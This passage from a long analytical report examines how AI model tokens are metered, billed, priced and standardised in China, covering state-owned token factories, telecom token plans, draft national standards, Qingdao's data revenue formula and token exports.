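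State-owned companies are already deeply involved in selling tokens. Besides China Telecom, city-owned companies in Jiaxing, Wenzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou have built token factories or platforms, according to Phoenix News's *这门生意，也被国资盯上了* (2026). The article cites Zhang Yang as saying that local state companies usually provide the money and machines while technology companies run the models. The state companies could therefore write a standard into their contracts with the technology companies. Wang's prediction, however, is about state companies as buyers of cloud services, and there is less evidence about that role.

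Certification has begun, but there is no national metering standard to base it on. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has started to assess how well companies deliver token services, according to a late-November commentary in *Shanghai Observer*. The commentary also reports that experts at the State Information Center want a common counting method, a conversion standard and third-party checks. Zhang Li, the law professor who spoke to *Legal Daily*, expects certification with continuing audits to turn inflated counts into breaches that a customer can prove. He says it would reduce false counts but not eliminate them.

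Contracts can also make a recommended standard binding, though this is not part of Wang's prediction. If a seller promises to count tokens according to the standard, a customer can sue when it doesn't. China's Standardization Law also requires companies to meet the standards they publicly claim to follow, so a seller that advertises compliance takes on a legal duty even if the standard is only recommended.

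Customers also have some protection without a token standard. Zhang points to the Supreme People's Court's rules on evidence, which let a court accept a customer's account of what the usage records contain if the company holding them refuses to produce them without good reason. A standard would make such a case easier, because the judge would not have to decide from scratch how the company should have counted.

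The industry ministry has applied the strongest pressure so far, through a channel that Wang's prediction also leaves out. Its notice requires companies to apply an existing series of standards for testing data-centre billing. The requirement covers cloud servers and storage everywhere, and computing services in typical regions first. Industry standards are formally voluntary, but a company that depends on the ministry for its licence has strong reason to comply. A national token standard would gain similar force if a later notice referred to it.

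### Could the law treat a token counter like an electricity meter?

China already has strict rules for instruments such as electricity meters. Under the Metrology Law, an official body must verify measuring instruments used to settle trades if they appear on a government list. The national work plan *2025年国家计量技术规范制定、修订计划* also covers manufacturers, with rules for licensing makers of measuring instruments and a separate text on the production conditions that electricity-meter factories must meet.

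Zhang told *Legal Daily* that token metering falls outside the measurement covered by this law, so compulsory verification cannot solve the problem. This is one scholar's opinion, not a court ruling, but the technical differences between electricity meters and token counters support it. An inspector can run a known current through an electricity meter, compare the reading and seal the case. A token counter is software on the seller's own servers, and the seller could change it the day after an inspection. The inspector would also need a correct count to compare with, which depends on the tokenizer the seller chose.

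Officials could in principle extend the law to software. They would then have to decide whether each new version of a counter needed a new inspection, and large sellers update their software constantly. Checking samples of real bills, as the industry ministry plans to do, seems more practical than certifying a counter once.

Metrology also has less binding tools. In a call for proposals, Fujian's market regulator (福建省市场监管局, 2026) invites local specifications for measurement methods, reference data and ways of tracing algorithms, as well as verification rules for physical instruments. Such a specification could set out test texts and a procedure for using them to check a seller's token count. It would give inspectors and courts a common method without requiring sellers to get an official seal before charging customers.

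### The May 2026 guideline on measuring AI

The market regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission issued a guideline on AI metrology in late May. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) lists its six parts: foundational support, general technology, core technology, technical standards for metrology, the metrology service industry, and the use of AI in metrology. *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities* (Tang, 2026) says the guideline targets bottlenecks such as opaque algorithms and a shortage of data.

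The guideline calls for research into monitoring the internal state of AI systems, so that people can measure, compare and trace the systems' performance. It supports national centres and new reference equipment for measuring algorithms, computing efficiency and data quality. It also covers applications in 14 fields, including manufacturing, healthcare and transport. A Chinese summary by Xinhua, carried by Huanqiu, gives the reliability of diagnostic algorithms as an example of what researchers should learn to measure.

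Neither Xinhua's English report nor the Chinese summary mentions tokens. The guideline is mainly about whether AI works reliably, so it has more to do with quality evaluation than with billing. The closest subject is computing efficiency, which could be measured in tokens per kilowatt-hour.

The guideline's provisions on datasets could still be useful for metering. They call for datasets of the highest measurement quality, standard reference datasets and test datasets, with a system for sharing them. These could include the reference texts that sellers would need to publish comparable token counts. The summaries do not propose this, but the market regulator would be well placed to maintain such texts because it sells no tokens.

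### Token standards that already exist

Several bodies have started work on token standards or rules, but China has not yet published a national standard for metering or billing. The table lists the known texts and projects.

| Text or project | Sponsor | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standards for data vocabulary | TC609 | Drafts open for comment in April 2026 | Chinese and English names and a definition of the token |
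| "Token service" series | Probably the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Due for release on 16 June 2026 | Token services |
| Test methods for data-centre billing | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | In use; companies are extending it to more regions | Accuracy of billing systems |
| Grading of token factories | Beijing's city government | Under study in December 2026 | Number of models, speed and other technical measures |
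| Rules for metering and settling sales abroad | Guangdong and other places | Under study in December 2026 | Services for foreign customers whose data stay in their own country or in China |
| Revenue-sharing rule | Qingdao Data Group | In trial use by June 2026 | Tokens as a measure of data supplied |

The vocabulary drafts have the clearest official status. Xinhua's *China solicits public opinions on 22 national standards for data sector* (2026) reports that they are meant to support teaching, research, business and technical exchange. The definition of the token probably belongs to the project "Data – Basic terminology". The T in its plan number, 20255407-T-907, marks it as a recommended standard.

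The "Token service" series is harder to assess. In early June, TMTPost announced that a seminar would release the standards with a new version of a platform for monitoring token services. The platform belongs to the research academy, so the academy is probably the sponsor. The announcement doesn't give the standards' titles or numbers, and its description of the platform covers speed and delay, not billing.

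Qingdao's state-owned data group did not wait for a national standard before using tokens to divide revenue among data suppliers. It used to count records or fields, which worked badly for long texts and images. It now also converts the data into tokens and averages the two measures, *Workers' Daily* reported. It then applies a weight for scarcity, such as 1.2 for data on high blood pressure and 3.0 for data on a rare muscle-wasting disease.

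Suppose one hospital supplies 1 million tokens of records on high blood pressure and another supplies 400,000 on the rare disease. Both weighted totals are 1.2 million, so the token part of the formula gives the hospitals equal shares. The weights matter as much as the count, and somebody has to choose them. This rule also uses tokens to measure the data going into a product, while customers pay for the tokens a model reads and writes, so a city could standardise one use without the other.

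Companies and researchers have been asking for something broader for months. At an industry event in July, Huang Wei of the research academy called for a common baseline and counting tools for the whole industry, modelled on the metering of mobile data, as Yang Hui (2026) reported in *AI时代Token成为“统一度量衡” 业内呼吁合力解决计费不透明等问题*. In September, Wang Wei of the national institute for data research told *Southern Metropolis Daily* that his institute would study how to build a statistical system for the token industry and how to evaluate results. On 7 December, the *Economic Information Daily* still described token metering as a subject of standards research, along with tracing, security and copyright.

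### The target of 30 data standards

In September 2024, six government bodies published a guide to the national data standards system, which sets a target of writing or revising at least 30 basic national standards by the end of 2026. The guide covers infrastructure, data management, training datasets, data pricing and several other subjects. It does not cover tokens, since Liu gave the token its Chinese name only 18 months later.

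By November 2025, TC609 had finished or was working on 59 technical documents and had issued 26 of them. National standards were moving more slowly. The China Electronics Standardization Institute reported that 22 had completed an approval procedure and 11 had been "officially approved". The phrase probably means that they had permission to start drafting, because the institute's list gives recent plan numbers for some projects and only dashes for others.

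In April 2026, 22 drafts were open for comment. Even if all of them became standards by the end of the year, they would fall eight short of the target of 30, unless the government also counted other texts, possibly including some from other committees. A project approved in autumn 2025 with an 18-month schedule would finish in spring 2027. However, the target's wording, "write or revise", is loose enough to include standards still in progress. The deadline looks tight, but the available figures do not show that the government has missed it.

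A technical document seems to be the quickest way for TC609 to deliver something on token metering. The committee had issued more than two dozen such documents in about a year, while its national standards were still in the early stages.

The guide is also relevant to state pricing, because its category for pricing data includes valuation models, pricing methods, cost accounting and price monitoring. These standards would cover data, not AI services, and a common method of valuing data is not an official price. But the data agency's June plan for datasets proposes valuing data in tokens, so a future standard on pricing data may well mention tokens.

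## How are tokens priced in China, and what would common billing rules change?

Companies in China set their own token prices. Rates published in May 2026 ranged from 0.02 yuan per million tokens for cached input to 2.66 yuan on one monthly plan. Common billing rules would not change these prices, but they would make bills easier to compare and price increases harder to hide.

### What customers pay

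Wang Yuntao, the engineer at the state research institute, counts more than 50 mainstream sellers of model services. He complains that they combine pay-per-use rates, monthly and yearly plans, and memberships in such complicated ways that buyers can't tell what they are paying for.

Developers usually pay for each token they use. In May, DeepSeek charged 0.02 yuan per million cached tokens and up to 2 yuan per million output tokens for its V4-Flash model, according to the Korean technology site Digital Today.

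That month the three state telecom operators also began promoting monthly token allowances, like those for mobile data. China Telecom launched trial plans nationwide on 17 May. *People's Daily* (2026) confirms the widely quoted price of 9.9 yuan for 10 million tokens. The table also draws on Digital Today and Cheng (2026), *Chinese telecom carriers turn AI tokens into mobile-style plans*, and the values in its last column are calculated.

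| Plan | Price (yuan) | Allowance | Yuan per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, individuals and families | 9.9 a month | 10 million tokens | 0.99 |
| | 29.9 a month | 40 million tokens | 0.75 |
| | 49.9 a month | 80 million tokens | 0.62 |
| China Telecom, developers and small businesses | 39.9 a month | 15 million tokens | 2.66 |
| | 299.9 a month | 250 million tokens | 1.20 |
| China Unicom Shanghai, one-person companies | From 1 on renewal | 1 million tokens | From 1.00 |
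| A plan in Jilin province | 15 a month | 7.5 million tokens | 2.00 |
| China Mobile Shanghai with Tencent | 1 | 400,000 tokens | 2.50 |
| China Mobile Hubei | 7.9 for the first month | 18,000 calls | Depends on the length of each call |

Whether the 9.9-yuan plan is cheap depends on the customer's mix of tokens. Ten million output tokens from V4-Flash would cost up to 20 yuan, about twice the price of the plan. But if 85% of a customer's tokens were cached, as in the OpenRouter traffic described in the first section, 10 million tokens would cost at most 3.17 yuan at DeepSeek's rates. The plan costs more than paying those rates once cached tokens exceed about half of the total.

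This comparison assumes that the plan deducts a full token for each cached token, which isn't clear from the published descriptions. The models also differ. China Telecom's plans cover its own TeleChat, Zhipu's GLM-5 and DeepSeek's older V3.2, and a customer might prefer one of those to V4-Flash.

China Mobile's Hubei branch sells calls instead of tokens, so the price per token depends on the length of each call. At 500 tokens per call, a plan of 18,000 calls would cover 9 million tokens at 0.88 yuan per million. At 50,000 tokens per call, the same plan would cover 900 million tokens at less than one fen (0.01 yuan) per million. The operator presumably limits the length of calls, because it would lose a lot of money on a customer whose calls were that long.

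Many people still pay nothing. Ouyang Rihui, the economist at the Central University of Finance and Economics, told *People's Daily* that companies can afford to give away simple questions and chats, which use few tokens, but not video. Heavy users already have sizeable bills. Li Lingran, an engineer in Beijing, told Xinhua that he spends over 200 yuan a month on tokens, which is more than he spends on his phone.

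Payment by results is the least developed option, and authorities were still studying it in August. Under the telecom plans, a customer uses up the allowance whether or not the model solves the problem.

### Rationing chips or winning customers

A July cover story in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, published in Singapore by The Business Times as *The AI token takeover in China* (2026), described a pricing dilemma for token sellers. Higher prices ration scarce computing power and protect profit margins, while lower prices encourage use, tie customers to a service and build market share.

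Token use and hardware costs are both rising fast. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing services company Infinigence AI, told Caixin that an average exchange with a model had grown from about 10,000 tokens, when reasoning models became common, to more than 50,000 this year. Alibaba Cloud said its token revenue had grown more than 15 times since the start of 2026. Meanwhile, some memory chips had more than doubled in price, and manufacturers had sold most of the coming year's output.

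Companies have responded by moving prices in opposite directions. Zhipu raised the prices of its model access by 83% in the first quarter of 2026, and use still grew by 400%, Ouyang and Huang report. If customers bought the same mix of services as before, revenue would have risen about ninefold. In May, DeepSeek cut the price of its flagship V4-Pro by 75%, according to Chang (2026), in *Insert token*. DeepSeek would need to sell four times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue.

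Zhipu's experience shows that a Chinese seller can raise prices sharply during a boom without losing its market. Ouyang and Huang also take it as proof that customers will pay more for good service, but the evidence for that is weaker. Demand for coding tools and agents was growing quickly anyway, and use might have risen even more at the old price. Zhipu was also short of computing power and had trouble with delays, so it may not have been able to serve many more customers.

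Common billing rules would limit one way around the dilemma, though they would not resolve it. A seller that doesn't want to announce a price rise can leave its price list unchanged and bill less of the input as cached. At the invented prices in the first section (2 yuan for fresh input and 0.4 for cached), a million input tokens cost 0.56 yuan if the seller bills 90% as cached, and 1.04 yuan if it bills 60% as cached. That is an 86% increase, slightly more than Zhipu's.

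### Inner Mongolia's trading platform

Inner Mongolia launched its token trading platform in May. The region's data exchange used the platform for its first token trade, a contract worth 2 million yuan for access to a model that generates video, as *Inner Mongolia Daily* reported in mid-September. The exchange's part in the deal had four steps:

1. It published the details of the offer.
2. It matched the buyer with the seller.
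3. It had both sides confirm the terms.
4. It handled the payment.

The seller delivered the service by opening an online connection to the model, and the contract charges by usage. It is unclear whether 2 million yuan is the final bill or the contract's expected value.

The trade was for metered use of one video model. It shows that an exchange can arrange and settle such a sale, which is useful for a buyer that needs a formal record of its purchases. But the newspaper doesn't give the token count, the price per token or the names of the parties, so other buyers can't use the deal as a reference price. It also doesn't mention an independent check of the seller's meter.

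Token trading has started slowly, with only one trade in the first four months after the launch. The exchange had handled 217 million yuan in trades of all kinds by October, according to Inner Mongolia News, so the token contract accounts for less than 1% of the total. Most buyers can sign up directly with a model company in a few minutes, and it isn't obvious what they gain by going through an exchange.

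In measures issued in August, six regional government departments called for standard trading rules, encouraged companies to buy through the platform and promised small firms cheaper access, TMTPost reported. If trade grows after that, it will be hard to tell whether companies find the platform useful or are responding to official encouragement.

### Qingdao's formula for sharing revenue

Qingdao's state-owned data group divides revenue among data suppliers by averaging a count of fields with a count of tokens and giving scarce data more weight. *Workers' Daily* reported that the group kept the field count to make the change to tokens gradual. For medical records, the group tokenizes only the details useful for training a model, such as sex, age and diagnosis. This protects patients' privacy and should stop a hospital from earning more by padding its notes.

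The formula's result depends heavily on how the group combines the two counts, because fields and tokens are different units and a record usually contains many more tokens than fields. The table uses invented hospitals to compare two ways of averaging the counts, with equal weights and no adjustment for scarcity.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Fields supplied | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens supplied | 1 million | 3 million |
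| Share of revenue if the group averages the raw counts | 27% | 73% |
| Share of revenue if it averages each hospital's percentages | 57.5% | 42.5% |

If the calculation uses raw counts, the fields hardly affect the split and Hospital B receives most of the money, but if it uses percentages, Hospital A receives most of it. *Workers' Daily* describes the result only as a weighted average, which fits either method.

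The formula measures how much data each supplier contributes, adjusted by someone's judgement of scarcity, but not how much the data improve a model. A million tokens of duplicate records would earn as much as a million tokens of new ones in the same category, unless the group removes duplicates first.

The newspaper reports that high-value datasets now make up more than 40% of the total, over three times the share a year earlier. This is weak evidence for the formula, because the newspaper doesn't define "high-value" or report any payments to suppliers. The country's supply of high-quality datasets also more than tripled in the year to June 2026, although that figure is a count and Qingdao's is a share. A better test would compare what each supplier earned under the old and new methods, and check whether suppliers of scarce data then provided more of it.

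### Who would gain from common rules?

Nobody has published a measurement of how common billing rules, such as shared token categories, affect prices or competition. The evidence in the table is about current conditions, and all the effects are predictions.

| Group | Current evidence | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large model companies | Wang Yuntao says some sellers bill cached input as fresh | Less room for hidden price rises |
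| Token factories | The same open model differs in speed, stability and cost between platforms | Stronger price competition |
| Resellers | Two of ten in Lin and colleagues' audit charged more than their own figures justified | Easier checks against the model company's records |
| Small buyers | Plans use different units, and prices per token differ fourfold | Easier comparison, though not necessarily lower prices |
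| Public purchasers | Local governments pay part of companies' token bills | Less public money spent on inflated counts |
| Foreign customers | Chinese models are popular abroad and much cheaper | Clearer invoices, with little effect on the larger obstacles |

Large model companies would probably find the rules easiest to follow. Suppose new billing software and audits cost every seller 3 million yuan a year. For ByteDance, which reports 180 trillion tokens a day for Doubao, that would be less than a hundredth of a fen per million tokens. For a seller with 10 billion tokens a day, it would be 0.82 yuan per million, close to the whole price of China Telecom's cheapest plan. Ouyang and Huang already expect economies of scale to concentrate the market in a few companies. Expensive rules would add to this, though simpler requirements for small sellers would help.

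The rules also wouldn't cover a lot of business. Zhipu earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from models it adapted and installed for particular customers, according to Ouyang and Huang. Those customers don't necessarily pay by the token.

For token factories, the effect on prices depends on how similar their products are. Two factories that run the same open model and bill by the same rules sell almost the same thing, so customers can choose on price and speed. This should favour well-run factories and could hurt the owners of badly run ones, including some local governments. But easier comparison also lets sellers watch and match each other's prices, which might weaken competition in a region with only two or three factories.

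Resellers would have to explain what a token in their plans is worth. Tencent's TokenHub and the telecom operators offer several companies' models through one account. Cao Feng of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told *People's Daily* that this saves customers from comparing prices and setting up a separate connection for each model. But if a plan deducts the same amount per token for every model, customers have a reason to use the most expensive model, and the reseller has a reason to steer them to a cheap one. A reseller that deducts more for expensive models should publish the rates. Common records would also let an auditor check that a reseller did not bill a customer for 1.2 million tokens when the model company had billed for only one million.

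Small buyers are the least able to do their own checking. Chen Zhiyu, a developer in Fujian, told *People's Daily* that the telecom plans were affordable and that transparent prices and clear choices mattered most. Common rules would help with both, but they wouldn't make China Telecom's 39.9-yuan business plan as cheap per token as its 9.9-yuan personal one. The business plans include features for coding and agents, and the company is free to charge more for them.

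A trusted token record could also help a small company borrow. In August, Bank of China lent 500,000 yuan to a firm in Hohhot that uses AI to inspect animal fodder and has little collateral. The bank considered the firm's token purchases along with its orders, technical qualifications and research ability, according to Xinhua's *AI 토큰 대출부터 몽골 앱 QR 결제까지...中 네이멍구의 '금융 혁신'* (2026). Because the bank considered all of these together, the loan doesn't show that token records predict repayment.

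Governments have a direct interest in accurate bills because they pay part of them. Beijing's E-Town, a development zone, offers companies vouchers that cover up to 65% of the cost of model services. Its platform deducts the subsidy as the company uses the model, according to Beijing E-Town (2026). Guizhou pays companies up to 500,000 yuan towards token purchases, Xing Can reported. With a 65% subsidy, a seller that overstates a bill by 100 yuan takes 65 yuan from the government and only 35 from the customer, who has less reason to complain.

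Public buyers could combine common billing rules with a minimum level of service. Wang Yuntao's institute and more than ten companies have published a baseline that requires at least 55 output tokens per second, a delay of at most 0.9 seconds before the first token, and a success rate of at least 99.9%. They plan to update it every quarter. Even at that success rate, an agent that makes 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one failure, so a contract should also state who pays for the retry.

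### Selling tokens abroad

Chinese officials and companies call AI services sold to foreign customers "token exports" (词元出海). Ouyang and Huang describe four forms: direct access to models, cloud services from data centres abroad, agents, and systems for particular industries. Direct access is the largest, and sellers charge for it by the token. The other three may use subscriptions or project fees, so token billing rules would affect them less.

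Low prices are the main attraction of Chinese models. Ouyang and Huang estimate that Chinese export prices are 5–10% of those for comparable foreign services, although a price per token doesn't account for differences between tokenizers. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese models handled 7.36 trillion tokens a week in March 2026, while American ones handled 3.54 trillion. If those price ratios held on the platform, Chinese models would have received only 9–17% of the combined spending, despite handling about twice as many tokens.

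Ouyang and Huang argue that such low prices leave too little money for research and for data centres abroad. They list other obstacles that a better invoice would not remove:

- Electricity costs 0.6 to 1.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Europe and the United States, compared with as little as 0.3 yuan for data centres in China.
- American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips.
- Foreign privacy laws restrict the use of customers' conversations to improve models in China.
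- Chinese companies have been slow to obtain the international security certificates that many business customers expect.

Local governments are building services for exporters. Xing Can reported that Guangdong completed a trial of the whole export process in April, covering products such as AI toys and access for developers. In August, construction began in Hohhot on a platform that will offer token measurement, cross-border payments and legal compliance checks, according to Xinhua's *China's Inner Mongolia ramps up green computing, AI service exports* (2026).

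A Chinese billing standard could give both sides of an export contract shared definitions of terms such as "cached input" and "failed request". It would bind a foreign customer only if the contract referred to it, and the customer would still have trouble inspecting a seller's logs in China. Clearer bills are also unlikely to reassure customers who worry about sending data to a Chinese company.

### Does charging by the token reward waste?

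A seller paid by the token earns more from a long answer than a short one. If a model gives the same advice in 1,000 tokens instead of 500, the charge for output doubles. Common billing rules could make the higher charge seem legitimate, because a wordy answer with a correct token count would comply with them.

Billing by other units has its own problems. Under China Mobile's plan in Hubei, which sells calls, the operator saves money if each answer is shorter or comes from a cheaper model. A seller paid by results has a reason to count doubtful cases as successes. The best defence against wordiness is probably to let customers compare the full cost of a task. Common billing rules would help if they required sellers to list hidden reasoning separately.

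Customers can also waste tokens, as Chinese technology companies have learned from their own staff. Some had treated heavy use of AI as a sign of skill or enthusiasm. A ByteDance employee told Chang that he used close to a billion tokens a month and still wasn't near the top of his department's ranking. Such a ranking is a poor measure even of spending, because at DeepSeek's V4-Flash rates a billion tokens could cost anything from 20 yuan, if all were cached, to 2,000 yuan, if all were output.

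Liu Jia (2026) reported in *China's Big Tech Turns Cautious on Staff Tokens* that several companies had begun to limit employees' token use by June. Tencent stopped giving all employees the same allowance and now distributes tokens according to their jobs and needs. Its managers also ruled out ranking users. At another company, a supervisor discusses an employee's results once the employee has used half the monthly quota. A worker at a third company said a department of about 20 people had spent around 50,000 yuan on tokens in one month and achieved nothing.

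These accounts are anonymous, and the last describes a single department, so they don't establish that AI is generally unproductive. They do show that token use can rise a lot without a matching rise in results, and that companies with a financial interest in AI no longer equate the two. This is a good reason not to measure economic success by token counts. It is a weaker argument against metering, since a company needs reliable counts to notice that a department has spent 50,000 yuan.

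Low prices may also encourage waste. Ouyang and Huang give the example of a video game character that uses 100,000 tokens an hour to chat with players. This costs $1 an hour at $10 per million tokens, but only five cents at $0.50, so developers can afford to put such characters everywhere. Ouyang and Huang estimate that this chat is worth less than $1 per million tokens, compared with hundreds or thousands of dollars for medical or legal work. But if players value the chat at 80 cents per million tokens, it is worth providing at 50 cents. A low-value use is wasteful only when it costs more than it is worth or takes scarce chips from someone who needs them more.

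### Could the rules outlast the unit?

A China Telecom manager told *People's Daily* that text message bundles became standard 20 years ago and mobile data bundles 10 years ago, and predicted that tokens would be next. He offered this history as a reason for confidence. It also suggests that a billing unit can lose its importance within a decade, as detailed rules for counting text messages would not have helped customers much once they paid for data.

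Tokens could likewise appear on fewer bills if customers come to prefer paying for completed tasks, though sellers would still need to count tokens to work out their costs. Rules that required every AI service to charge by the token would then make better contracts harder to offer.

Standard-setters can reduce this risk by regulating billing records and letting sellers choose the unit. A company could charge by the token, the call or the completed task, as long as it defined the unit and kept records that support the bill. The categories would still need regular review, because a rule written in 2023 might have left out hidden reasoning, which can now be the largest item on a bill.

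### Would better data give the state more influence over prices?

Comparable bills would let officials see which companies were raising or cutting prices, and for which customers. That could make it easier for officials to intervene, but Liu announced no price controls, and Beijing's plan for the token economy promises to explore market-based pricing.

The government already has considerable influence over token prices without a token standard. State-owned operators set the prices of their own plans, and E-Town's largest subsidy reduces the customer's price for a 2-yuan service to 0.70 yuan. In July, Guangdong opened a token trading and services centre to work on common standards and independent audits, among other things. According to Xing Can, the centre is also meant to help good tokens sell at good prices, though it would presumably do this through the market.

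Ouyang and Huang, both academics, go further and propose that the National Data Administration and the industry ministry publish an index of "token efficiency" and include it in assessments of the industry. Efficient companies would get better access to computing power and government contracts. Officials could then affect which companies survive without setting prices. The agency has not adopted the proposal.

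The risk depends partly on what sellers have to report. To bill correctly, a company needs to record token counts and prices and show them to the customer. The government doesn't need to collect every transaction, because inspectors can check a sample. Bills don't show a company's costs, so officials who wanted to stop sales below cost would also have to demand the company's accounts. That would be a much clearer sign of price regulation than a common invoice format.
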